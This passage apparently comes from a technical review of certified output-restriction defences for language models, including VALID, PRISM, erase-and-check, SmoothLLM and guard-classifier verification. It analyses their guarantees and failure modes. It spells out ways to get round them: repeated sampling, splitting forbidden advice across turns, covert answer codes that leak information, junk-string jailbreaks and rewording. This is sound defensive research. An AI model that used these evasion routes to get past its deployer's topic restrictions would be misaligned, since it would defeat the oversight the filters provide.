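Because the worst response determines ε, removing a few responses from the off-topic collection can make a certificate much tighter. For the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues removed SQuAD answers that weren't clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could answer a question about geography or about a disease. They also focused on responses of at least 10 tokens, reasoning that modern models rarely write shorter ones. When Zhang and colleagues prepared SQuAD in a similar way, the number of examples fell from about 98,200 to 5,800.

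In the news data, the guide gave its highest probabilities to junk text, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated many times. The researchers therefore reported the 99.99th percentile as the maximum, leaving out the highest one in 10,000 values.

Both choices are defensible. A repeated place name is harmless, so a deployer could leave it out of F. But short answers are the hardest to certify, and a real F may contain some that matter. To make the medical certificate match its chatbot, a deployer could have the software refuse every answer under 10 tokens, although this would also block short correct ones.

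### Computing and waiting time

Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight H100s, Nvidia processors built for data centres. Scoring a response with it is also cheap, because the guide has about one fortieth of the main model's parameters. The larger running cost comes from redrawing. With a rejection chance φ and at most T draws, the average works out as:

expected draws = (1 − φᵀ) / (1 − φ)

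With φ = 0.15 and T = 5, this gives (1 − 0.15⁵) / 0.85, or about 1.18 draws, so the main model uses about 18% more computing than it would without VALID. With φ = 0.99, the expected number is 4.9, and when every draw fails it is 5. Off-topic requests use the most computing, since the main model may write five full answers before the system abstains. This is a drawback for a deployer who restricts topics to save computing, and an input filter that needs little computing, placed in front of VALID, would reduce it.

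In the experiment, going from one draw to five only about halved false refusals, for thresholds above 2. If every on-topic prompt had the same 15% chance of rejection per draw, five draws would have almost eliminated false refusals. Some on-topic questions must therefore have led to answers that were rejected almost every time. Five draws are still worthwhile, because they loosen the bound by a factor of only five.

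The gain also depends on temperature, which controls how random the main model's choices are. Emde and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature near zero, the model writes almost the same answer each time, so drawing another answer achieves little.

Judging from the algorithm, the software needs the main model's probability for every token it draws, although the researchers didn't study this requirement in a working product. A deployer running an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities, but one renting a closed model depends on the supplier to provide them.

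Second, many chatbots display words as the model produces them, but one using VALID would have to wait for the complete response, because VALID compares the two models over the whole text. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer would appear after six seconds, and five draws in a row would take 30. The deployer could shorten the wait by generating all five at once, but would then use the compute for five answers every time.

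### Do larger guides help?

Emde and colleagues compared the 184-million-parameter medical guide with two smaller ones, using answers written by the main model. At 10% false refusals, the median constriction ratio was 10²⁴ for a guide with 27 million parameters, 10³⁵ for one with 60 million and 10³³ for the largest. The smallest guide was clearly the worst. The largest did slightly better than the middle one on the hardest responses and reached a given ε with fewer false refusals. The researchers suspect the largest guide had begun to memorise its limited training data. They didn't test bigger guides because few organisations have large models trained on a single subject.

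More data of the same kind may not help either. Zhang and colleagues trained a VALID guide on 20,000 medical examples, a tenth as many as the original guide, and it separated on-topic from off-topic answers slightly better.

PRISM, the paper's own method, used the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, as its guide and kept Llama-3-8B as the main model. Without further training, the guide caught fewer than 20% of off-topic dataset answers. Training it on 20,000 medical examples and 20,000 off-topic ones took less than a day on an A100, an older Nvidia processor.

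The two most successful versions of PRISM use the off-topic examples differently. PRISM-GA raises the guide's probability for medical text and lowers it for off-topic text. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the released VALID guide on the certified PubMedQA test, where the unrestricted model scored 72.5%:

| Guide | Score at ε = 10⁻⁵ (%) | Score at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ (%) |
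|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8 | 0.4 |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4 | 72.4 |

VALID's scores here are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which off-topic responses they used to set the thresholds for this test. A set of responses with a harder worst case would force a lower threshold, which could explain the gap. If so, how much a certificate lowers the scores depends heavily on which off-topic responses the deployer collects.

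Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with real conversations, using 1,000 non-medical ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's exchanges with 25 language models. VALID achieved a bound below 1 on these responses only by refusing more than half of legitimate medical answers. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC achieved meaningful bounds with fewer than 20% false refusals.

The researchers also had a model write 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID caught 86% of the off-topic answers but also refused 17.1% of legitimate medical answers, which greatly outnumbered the mathematics problems. These false refusals were the main reason it scored only 0.482 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed off-topic answers with false refusals. The researchers cite that score to conclude that VALID is easily tricked by the disguised problems, though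 it mainly reflects the false refusals. The certificate did fail, since VALID couldn't give a meaningful bound with fewer than 30% false refusals. Both PRISM versions caught every disguised problem.

PRISM-BC's results call for more caution than PRISM-GA's. A language model's probabilities over all possible texts sum to 1, so it can't give high probabilities to many different long responses. A classifier has no such limit, so it could give high scores to any number of forbidden responses. VALID's inequality still holds with the classifier's score in place of G(y), but the bound is useless for any forbidden response that gets a high score. PRISM-BC therefore has much the same weakness as an ordinary guard classifier. Both PRISM versions also need examples of off-topic text, which VALID's guide doesn't.

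The choice of pretrained model can also affect the rate of false refusals. In the main experiment, which used Llama-3.2-1B, PRISM-GA's rate was 1.6% on dataset answers and 3.1% on generated ones. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it rose to 10.4%, while PRISM-BC's stayed at about 0.1%.

PRISM appears to be the only published extension of VALID, and its medical tests certify the same 8-billion-parameter model as the original. No one seems to have published a trial with a frontier model (one of the most capable available). A stronger main model might write clearer on-topic answers, but it might also phrase them in ways to which a small guide model assigns low probability, so the false refusal rates measured on Llama-3-8B may not apply to stronger models.

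## What does the certificate leave unproved?

A certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ from VALID limits the chance that one prompt produces one exact forbidden response, but a deployer usually wants to know how likely the chatbot is to give forbidden advice in any wording over months of use by many people.

### One wording or any wording

Suppose a piece of tax-fraud advice has 40 places where the writer can choose between two equally good words, so the same advice has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, wordings. If the probability of each wording is bounded by 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 100. No probability can exceed 1, so this total places no limit on the chance that the model gives the advice.

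The true probability could be as bad as this total suggests. Some prompt might lead the main model to give the advice every time, producing each of the trillion wordings with probability 10⁻¹². Each wording would then be 100 times less likely than its bound, so VALID would release all of them. The user would get tax-fraud advice on every request even though the certificate was correct.

A filter can have a domain certificate even if it ignores topic entirely. For example, a filter could draw a single response from the main model and release it only if the model gave it a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less. No response could then reach the user with a higher probability, so the filter would have a domain certificate of 10⁻⁹ for any forbidden set. But if the main model gives each token a probability of 0.5 on average, every response of 30 tokens or more would pass, whatever its subject. A small ε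 therefore doesn't show that a filter restricts topics. The evidence that VALID does so comes from the experiments, in which its bounds were much lower for off-topic responses than for on-topic ones.

Adding the atomic limits over the whole forbidden set F would bound the chance of any forbidden response, but Emde and colleagues call this sum intractable. The main models in their Shakespeare and news experiments have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10¹⁶² sequences of 30 tokens, and nobody can say exactly which belong to F.

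### A bound on the whole forbidden set

With a different threshold, the deployer wouldn't need to list F. Emde and colleagues don't derive the bound below, but it follows from their proof with one change to the algorithm. VALID's threshold, kN, grows with the length of the response. Suppose the software instead uses a fixed threshold k for responses of every length:

release y only if log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k

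With at most T draws, the same proof then gives:

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^k × G(y)

The factor T × 2^k is now identical for every response. Adding up both sides over all the responses in F gives:

P(the response to x lies in F) ≤ T × 2^k × G(F)

G(F) is the probability that the guide would produce any forbidden response if it wrote a text itself. Vyas and colleagues use the same addition to bound groups of outputs in their copyright method. The result is the kind of certificate a deployer would most want, because it covers every prompt and every wording.

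The deployer could estimate G(F) by testing. The guide receives no prompt, so an attacker can't influence its output, and random samples are a fair test. If the judge flags none of a million samples, the 3/n bound limits G(F) to 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, provided that the judge catches every forbidden text.

However, a fixed threshold would reject most long answers, including legitimate ones. In Emde and colleagues' artificial example, the log ratio of an on-topic response equals its number of tokens. The table shows the effect of a fixed threshold there, with one draw and a million clean samples from the guide.

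| Fixed threshold k | Longest on-topic response accepted (tokens) | Bound on the chance of any forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 15 | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | Vacuous |

Each additional token doubles the bound. To accept on-topic answers of 100 tokens, the deployer would have to set k to 100, and would then need about 4 × 10³⁰ clean samples to get a bound below 1.

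Real answers are likely to be accepted less often than those in the example. For a 100-token answer to pass a fixed threshold of 10, the main model could give each token, on average, only about 7% more probability than the guide does. The medical guide was much smaller than the main model and wasn't given the question, so its probabilities would rarely be that close to the main model's.

A better guide would narrow the gap between the two models' probabilities, but even a perfect guide wouldn't close it. Suppose users ask a million different questions equally often, and no two questions share an answer. A perfect guide would reproduce the overall mix of answers, so it would give each answer one millionth of the probability that the main model gives it after the right question, a log ratio of about 20. Unlike the gap in the table, this ratio doesn't grow with the length of the answer, so a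 fixed threshold could become practical if guides came close to perfect.

VALID's actual threshold gives a similar bound for responses of a single length, but the bound is too loose to be useful. For 30 tokens and the medical threshold of 5.35, the factor 2^(kN) is about 2 × 10⁴⁸. The bound would be below 1 only if the guide's total probability of writing any forbidden text of that length were less than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹, which is too small to confirm by sampling.

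### The sample that stands in for the forbidden set

The deployer can calculate VALID's atomic bound for any response, even one nobody has seen before, from the response's length and the guide's score. If a new piece of forbidden advice turns up, the deployer can run the guide on it once to get a proved limit for that exact wording.

The domain certificate depends on the highest atomic limit in F, which nobody knows. Emde and colleagues use the highest limit in their off-topic collection instead, a substitution they describe as standard practice in machine learning evaluation. Their proof covers every prompt, but it establishes ε only for responses in the collection. For the rest of F, ε is an estimate with the same weakness as a test result.

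One can learn little from a sample about the most extreme member of a large set. Suppose a deployer draws 5,800 forbidden responses at random, about as many as Zhang and colleagues kept from SQuAD, and finds that all their bounds are below ε. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.05% of the responses in F could still have bounds above ε. If F contained a trillion wordings, that would be about 500 million responses, and an attacker can search for them specifically.

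The collection may also differ from the responses attackers want. In the medical experiment, it consisted of answers to general-knowledge questions, which share few words with medical research. Advice on defrauding a health insurer would share many more words with the guide's training text, so its bound would probably be higher.

A deployer could reduce this problem by red-teaming the guide before launch. A language model could write forbidden responses in the style of the guide's training text, then repeatedly vary the ones with the highest bounds. If the search found a response with a bound above ε, the deployer could lower k and accept more false refusals. But a failed search wouldn't prove that no such response exists.

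### Where the guide misjudges a response

Unlike the ideal oracle, the guide has learned only which sequences of words resemble its training text. Emde and colleagues warn that in most cases the guide might not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings.

For example, a medical chatbot might tell a patient to take a tablet with alcohol when it should say never to do so. Suppose both answers have 20 tokens, the main model assigns them equal probability, and the guide assigns the dangerous one a probability 100 times lower. Their log ratios then differ by about 6.6 in total, or 0.33 per token. This is small compared with the medical threshold of 5.35 per token, so VALID would usually accept both or reject both.

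The theorem still holds for the dangerous answer, but the bound is likely to be high or vacuous. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can stop a model from discussing other subjects but probably can't make it behave as its developers intend within the permitted subject. A deployer could add a guard classifier trained to recognise dangerous medical advice, but the evidence that the classifier works would come from tests.

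The guide also scores each answer without taking the user's question into account. "Once a year" is a sensible answer when a user asks a tax chatbot how often to file a return, but it is off-topic and, as Emde and colleagues put it, terrible advice when the user asks how often to shower. The guide gives the answer the same score in both cases, so VALID may release it in both.

This is consistent with the certificate, because F is a set of responses and "Once a year" isn't one of them. To cover such cases, the deployer would have to define F as a set of question-and-answer pairs. The guide would then need the question as input, so an attacker could influence its score through the prompt.

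Emde and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the main model to be as explicit as possible, so that it repeats the subject in its answer. In "You should shower once a year", the word "shower" is rare in writing about tax, which gives the guide something to detect. However, fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the model will do this, and a user could ask it to reply in as few words as possible. The deployer could also reject very short responses, but would then lose some correct ones.

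A prompt may also get the main model to include text that the guide scores highly, which would loosen the bound.

### Repeated attempts and long conversations

VALID's bound applies to a single prompt and the response to it, and q attempts can multiply it by up to q. With the certificate of 10⁻⁵ from the medical experiment, the probability of getting the worst response in the collection at least once in 1,000 attempts is at most 1%. For 100,000 attempts, the bound rises to 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

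This calculation covers a single wording of the forbidden advice. The certificate doesn't limit the total chance across all wordings, which could be much higher on each call. If that total were 1% per call, 100 independent calls would have a 63% chance of producing forbidden advice at least once.

An experiment on image generators showed this kind of increase. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* describes VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on a system based on CP-k, the copyright algorithm that inspired VALID. The attacker repeats a prompt and keeps the image that most resembles a copyrighted one. When the prompt was the copyrighted image's caption, the chance of an infringing image rose from 0.40% for one attempt to 13.64% with repetition. With prompts optimised for the attack, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. The tested system accepted a fixed share of images, those with the lowest log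 ratios, whereas CP-k uses a fixed threshold. The published theorem for CP-k therefore doesn't directly apply to the tested system.

The certificate partly covers a conversation of several turns. At each turn, the prompt x contains the new message and the earlier messages and replies. The theorem holds for every x, so no conversation history can raise the probability of a given reply above its bound. In OffTopicEval, by contrast, one off-topic answer made some models much more likely to give another.

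A user can ask for forbidden advice in parts. In the earlier worked example, a 30-token response with a guide average of 1% per token had a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹², so an attacker who found the best possible prompt would need about 480 billion attempts on average. If the attacker splits the response into three parts of 10 tokens and the guide's average stays the same, each part has a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the attacker would need about 7,800 attempts per part, or 24,000 in total. Splitting helps because the attacker can keep each part and retry only the next one.

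The deployer could have the guide score all of the chatbot's replies in a conversation as one text. The bound would then cover the replies together, with an extra factor of T for each turn. But several ordinary answers with low log ratios would leave part of the allowance unused, and a later off-topic reply could use it. The attacker could also request each part in a new conversation. To prevent this, the deployer would have to recognise returning users or limit how many attempts each one can make.

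A user can also extract forbidden information without receiving any forbidden text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves this for near access-freeness, the copyright condition behind VALID, by constructing a model whose output looks almost random. The model stores its training data as ones and zeros, and each prompt names a position in that data. The safe model returns 1 half the time. With k = 0.1, the constructed model can return 1 about 53.6% of the time if the stored digit is 1, and 46.4% of the time if it is 0. After about 2,000 repetitions of a prompt, the more frequent answer is correct roughly 99.9% of the time, so a user who queries every position enough times can reconstruct the whole dataset.

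A user could try a simpler version of this with a topic-restricted chatbot. They could tell a tax chatbot to write "once a year" for yes and "every quarter" for no, then ask yes-or-no questions about another subject. If the main model followed this instruction, every reply would be acceptable text about tax, with nothing in it to lower the guide's score. Getting a long set of instructions this way would be slow, but the certificate does not limit it.

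### Criticism of the copyright method

Other objections to near access-freeness concern copyright law. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that comparison with a safe model is both too strict and too lenient as a test of whether an output infringes copyright.

They are too strict because the law allows many uses of protected work. For example, the US Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying. A safe model trained without the original song would assign the parody a very low probability, so a filter based on that model could block it.

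The technical part of the objection also applies to topic restriction, although topic restriction has no equivalent of fair use because the deployer decides what to allow. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a near access-free model may suppress harmless content because one of the safe models assigns it a low probability. VALID can reject a correct medical answer for the same reason if the guide was trained on too little similar text. This is consistent with the large losses on MMLU-Med, where the correct answers had a different format from the guide's training text.

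The comparisons are too lenient because protected material can reach a safe model indirectly. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Andy Warhol, who made 16 portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Removing the photograph from the training data would not make a model safe, because a model trained on the portraits could still reproduce protected elements of the photograph.

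A guide could learn off-topic material in a similar way. Medical research includes papers on insurance fraud and poisoning, and a deployer might want to forbid advice on either. The guide in the medical experiment also learned from answers written by Llama-3-8B, the unrestricted main model, so it would have trained on any that strayed off topic. The theorem would still hold, but the bounds for responses similar to the off-topic material would be looser.

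This problem is easier to fix for topics than for copyright. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* points out that even properly licensed works can contain material from other copyrighted works. Its remedy requires a dataset in which no two items derive from the same copyrighted work, and it estimates that people could assemble one with tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense. A reviewer cleaning a guide's training data, by contrast, can check each passage separately for anything the deployer wants to forbid. The medical guide used about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, which is a large but imaginable number to check.

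Another objection doesn't apply to VALID because of how the algorithm works. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that the copyright algorithm that combines two models can reproduce a work word for word. Suppose a user describes the ideas in a poem, and one model always responds with the poem while the other gives it only a tiny probability. The copyright algorithm takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text, so only the poem has a probability above zero. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the poem certain. The paper suggests that a prompt summarising the themes of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could retrieve the whole book in this way.

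VALID avoids this problem because its limit on draws stops any response from becoming more than T times as likely as it was under the main model.

The sharpest legal criticism of near access-freeness also doesn't apply to topic restrictions. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that near access-freeness rests on a misunderstanding of the law, because a person who copied a work can't excuse it by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A topic restriction concerns only what the response contains, so it doesn't matter where the model learned it.

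However, topic restriction is harder than copyright protection in one respect, because it has to block an idea in any wording, while copyright covers only the idea's expression. Vyas and colleagues note that a few bits of leaked information are unlikely to infringe copyright, since a work needs a minimum amount of content to be protected. But a single short sentence may be enough to convey tax-fraud advice that a deployer has forbidden.

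The two methods also protect against different people. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proposes a replacement for near access-freeness that protects only "blameless" users, who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never been trained on it. It does not cover malicious users, who can always induce copying. This is reasonable for copyright, where the user may be responsible for the result, but a deployer who restricts topics needs protection from users who try to get around the restriction.

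## Do other certified methods avoid these limits?

VALID's certificate covers every prompt but limits each forbidden wording separately. An older method, erase-and-check, blocks a harmful request before the model writes anything, so the number of possible wordings of the answer doesn't matter. However, its guarantee covers only requests to which an attacker has added a few tokens.

### Deleting what an attacker may have added

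*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method designed to stop junk strings like the one that fooled Emde and colleagues' hypothetical health chatbot. The method uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt and on every version made by deleting up to d tokens in a permitted way. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

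Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to P in places the method allows for. One of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves P, which the filter flags, so the software blocks the prompt.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If they can only go at the end, the software checks the full prompt and d shortened versions, or d + 1 texts. If they can go anywhere as a single block, the number is roughly d times the length of the prompt. If they can be scattered, it grows much faster. For a 100-token prompt and up to three scattered tokens, the software has to check the full prompt and every way of deleting one, two or three tokens:

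1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

For up to six scattered tokens, it would have to check about 1.27 billion texts.

Kumar and colleagues measured running times with DistilBERT, a small language model they trained as a filter. On one A100 processor, the method took about 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds for up to two, 4.59 for up to four and 28.11 for up to six. Their test prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens, because the filter couldn't have checked a billion texts in 28 seconds. A faster version for added endings checks a random 30% of the remainders. It caught more than 90% of attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it loses the guarantee because it skips checks.

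The certified accuracy is the share of harmful requests that the method is guaranteed to block after any permitted attack. It is provably at least the filter's accuracy on the original requests, so the researchers could measure it without running any attacks. It was 92% on 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 harmful requests with DistilBERT. By comparison, attackers who added 20 junk tokens cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful requests to as low as 16%.

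These figures combine a proof with a test. The proof guarantees that adding tokens to a request the filter flags won't get it past the filter, but only a test can measure how many harmful requests the filter flags before any tokens are added. By the 3/n rule, 120 correct results allow a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests.

Every extra check is also another chance to refuse a legitimate request. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, independently each time, 21 checks would block about 2% of safe prompts, and 166,751 checks would block practically all of them. Real errors are less independent than this. Llama 2 passed 97% of safe prompts when the software deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster with blocks deleted from anywhere. DistilBERT passed 119 of 120 safe prompts even with up to six scattered deletions. Kumar and colleagues think this is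 because they had also trained it on fragments of safe prompts.

A deployer could replace the harm filter with one that detects off-topic requests, and the proof would still hold, but false refusals would be harder to avoid. Deleting words from a harmless request rarely makes it harmful, but it can easily change the subject. A tax chatbot should answer "How do I open a restaurant account for tax purposes?", but without the last four words the question becomes "How do I open a restaurant". A filter trained to accept such fragments will also accept the same words from a user who wants to open a restaurant, which would lower the certified accuracy.

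### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing certificates come from work on image classifiers. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the answer. SmoothLLM, published in 2023, applies the idea to jailbreaks. It randomly changes some characters in each of N copies of a prompt, gets the model's response to each copy, and refuses the request if most responses are refusals. This can work because changing a few characters often disables a junk string.

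The original proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the junk string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, using attacks based on 500 malicious requests. The attacks became gradually less successful as more characters changed, instead of failing abruptly. For random character changes and junk strings aimed at Llama 2, the researchers fitted this curve:

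attack success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve falls to 5% at about 5.5 changed characters and never drops below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters of its string have changed. From this they calculate a lower limit on the probability that the vote ends in a refusal. In their example, k is 6, ε is 5%, and a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character junk string. The software changes 24 of the prompt's characters at random. At least six of the changes fall within the string 97.8% of the time, so the model refuses a single copy with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93%.

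The researchers aim for a 95% chance of refusal and suggest ten copies, although three are enough by their formula. Fewer than 30 copies would bring the chance that the attack wins the vote below one in a billion. Voting can thus make a fairly reliable refusal extremely reliable, as long as the 5% limit holds for each individual attack.

The experiments don't establish this, because the fitted curve averages over many attacks. If one attack in 20 survives every alteration and the other 19 always fail, the average success rate is again 5%, but no number of copies will stop the attack that survives. The value of ε also comes from known attacks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

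Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, add a repair step. Models can behave unpredictably when they read garbled text, so the software first alters each copy and then cleans it up, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating it. The paper's main theorem applies to any defence of this voting type. For the vote to end in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that the model refuses each altered copy with probability at least:

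1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ε = 5%, this comes to 89% with ten copies and 62% with 100. For ε = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires at least 42 copies, however reliably the model refuses each one. The formula is stricter than Kumarappan and Mehrotra's calculation because it uses Hoeffding's inequality. The theorem doesn't show that the model will refuse the altered copies often enough. Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of the text the software alters, and a deployer would have to check that assumption on particular attacks.

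In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a certificate that doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. Their software makes copies of the prompt, hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each, and takes a vote across the copies on whether the request is harmful. The deployer's instructions always stay visible. They also train the model to judge requests from the tokens that remain. They certify a radius, the number of tokens an attacker can change without being able to reverse the vote.

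Cheng and colleagues report a median radius of eight tokens when 70% of tokens are visible. They also report that the success rate of attacks with optimised junk strings fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

The reported radius can't be right. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, any single token is visible in 70% of the copies. Changing that token could reverse the result in all of those copies, which are a majority, so the method can't certify even one changed token at this setting. The error is in the theorem's final step. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The proof shows that the winning side's lead in the vote must be greater than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem states the threshold as 1 − 2ρ.

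The next table compares the reported radii with the largest the proof allows, even if every copy votes the same way. MMLU accuracy measures how well the model answers ordinary exam questions when it sees only part of the text.

| Tokens visible (%) | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 20 | 24 | 3 | 48.6 |
| 30 | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
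| 50 | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
| 70 | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

To certify six changed tokens, the software must hide 90% of the user's message, and the model then scores only slightly above the 25% it would get by guessing. The measured fall in attack success is only a test result, but it doesn't depend on the theorem, so it may still be correct.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains that erase-and-check and smoothing certificates are conditional and guarantee nothing when an attacker rewords the whole request.

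### Proving that a guard classifier has no gaps

Another approach is to examine the classifier itself. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note that the safety claims for guard classifiers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, are based on red-teaming. They tried to prove that a classifier flags every prompt in a region of harmful prompts.

They define such a region by the classifier's internal numbers, not by words. A classifier of this type first converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, x₁ to x_m, called activations. Its final layer then multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

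z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. To build a region, the researchers ran 10,000 toxic examples through the classifier and drew a box around their activations, which sets a lowest and highest value for each number. They also rotated the box to fit the data more tightly, which doesn't change the scores.

The lowest score in the box is easy to find. Because the score always rises with z, it is lowest when each activation with a positive weight takes its lowest permitted value and each activation with a negative weight takes its highest. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

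For example, suppose b is 0 and there are two activations. The first has weight 2 and lies between 1 and 3, and the second has weight −1 and lies between 0 and 4. The lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which gives a score of about 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, the box contains a counterexample, a point that the classifier doesn't flag.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and found counterexamples for all three. However, each classifier had already missed some of the toxic examples used to build the regions. The lowest scores among these examples were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80). Any region that contains a missed example contains a counterexample, so a single box around all the examples was certain to contain one. Running the classifiers on the same 10,000 examples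 would have revealed these failures without building any regions.

The researchers also grouped similar examples and drew a smaller box around each group. They found counterexamples in these boxes too, though this wasn't guaranteed, because the grouping can leave out unusual examples.

If a classifier flagged every example, the check would be more useful because it would also cover the space between those examples. But some points in a box may not correspond to any possible text, and the researchers can't convert a counterexample back into a prompt to find out.

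They also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the activations of the toxic examples and calculated how much of the probability lies above the threshold. The table shows this coverage at two thresholds. It also shows the share of 100 harmless examples that the classifier wrongly flagged, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The first threshold balances the two kinds of error, and the second is low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a separate test.

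| Classifier | Coverage, balanced threshold (%) | Harmless flagged (%) | Coverage, low threshold (%) | Harmless flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90 | 25 | 98 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 3 | 80 | 3 |
| BERT | 55 | 6 | 100 | 59 |

BERT reached full coverage only by flagging more than half of the harmless examples. Higher coverage also didn't always mean better results on ordinary tests. At the balanced threshold, GPT-2 had the highest coverage but caught only 85 of the 100 harmful test examples, while Llama caught all 100. Coverage measures how a classifier treats the fitted distribution, which may not closely resemble real prompts.

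A region also has to contain the prompts a deployer cares about. A box built for Llama from 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23% of new ones, so even a perfect certificate for that box would not have covered the other 77%. Off-topic requests would probably be even harder to enclose, because they can be about anything except the permitted subject.

### Why nobody can verify a whole language model

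Kezins and colleagues checked only the final layer because verifying everything before it is much harder. The rest of the classifier is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Researchers can try to verify a network by choosing a range for each input number, then calculating the possible range of every number in each successive layer, up to the output. If the entire output range is above the threshold, they have a proof.

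The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation loses track of how numbers depend on each other. Suppose a number lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts it from itself. The true answer is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives a range from −1 to 1. A transformer combines its numbers many times in each layer, and Kezins and colleagues explain that the errors build up until the bound is too loose to be useful. Exact methods avoid these errors, but they require far too much computing for a deep transformer.

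Language adds a second difficulty. In image recognition, changing every pixel slightly leaves the picture looking the same, so researchers can look for a proof that covers all such small changes. Prompts have no equivalent, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. There are also far too many prompts to check them all.

Researchers continue to make progress on individual parts of the network, such as attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens (*Vertex-Softmax*, 2026; *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, 2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes certification as a fundamental challenge for these models and turns to formal language theory for a different approach. Even an exact verifier would need a precise mathematical definition of "off-topic",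 which no one has for free text. VALID avoids the verification problem because its proof uses only the probabilities the two models produce, not how they calculate them.

### Allowing only approved outputs

A deployer can also design the system so that it can't produce a forbidden response. Suppose that staff write 500 approved answers, and the language model only chooses which one to show. If none of the 500 is in F, then for every prompt x:

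P(the response to x lies in F) = 0

This guarantee doesn't depend on the model or the attacker. The staff can confirm it by reading 500 texts.

Restricting the system to approved answers makes it less useful. It can't answer a question that nobody foresaw, do a calculation with the user's own figures or explain an answer in simpler words. It can also choose an approved answer that doesn't fit the question, such as "Once a year" when the user asks how often to shower.

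A user could still agree on a code with the model, as described earlier, but communicating this way would be slow because each choice among 500 answers can carry at most nine bits of information.

Grammars allow more variety. A grammar is a formal set of rules for what a text may look like. For example, it might allow only sentences of the form "Your payment of [amount] is due on [date]". At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero, so no prompt can make the model write text that breaks them. Developers often use grammars to make a model produce valid code or fill in a form.

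However, a grammar controls the form of a response, and harmless parts can combine into a harmful response. A template with ten blanks and 20 permitted entries for each allows about ten trillion texts, far more than anyone could read. If a supermarket's recipe template accepted any product in the shop, the model could combine food with bleach. A single blank for free text would remove most of the protection, because the model could write anything in it.

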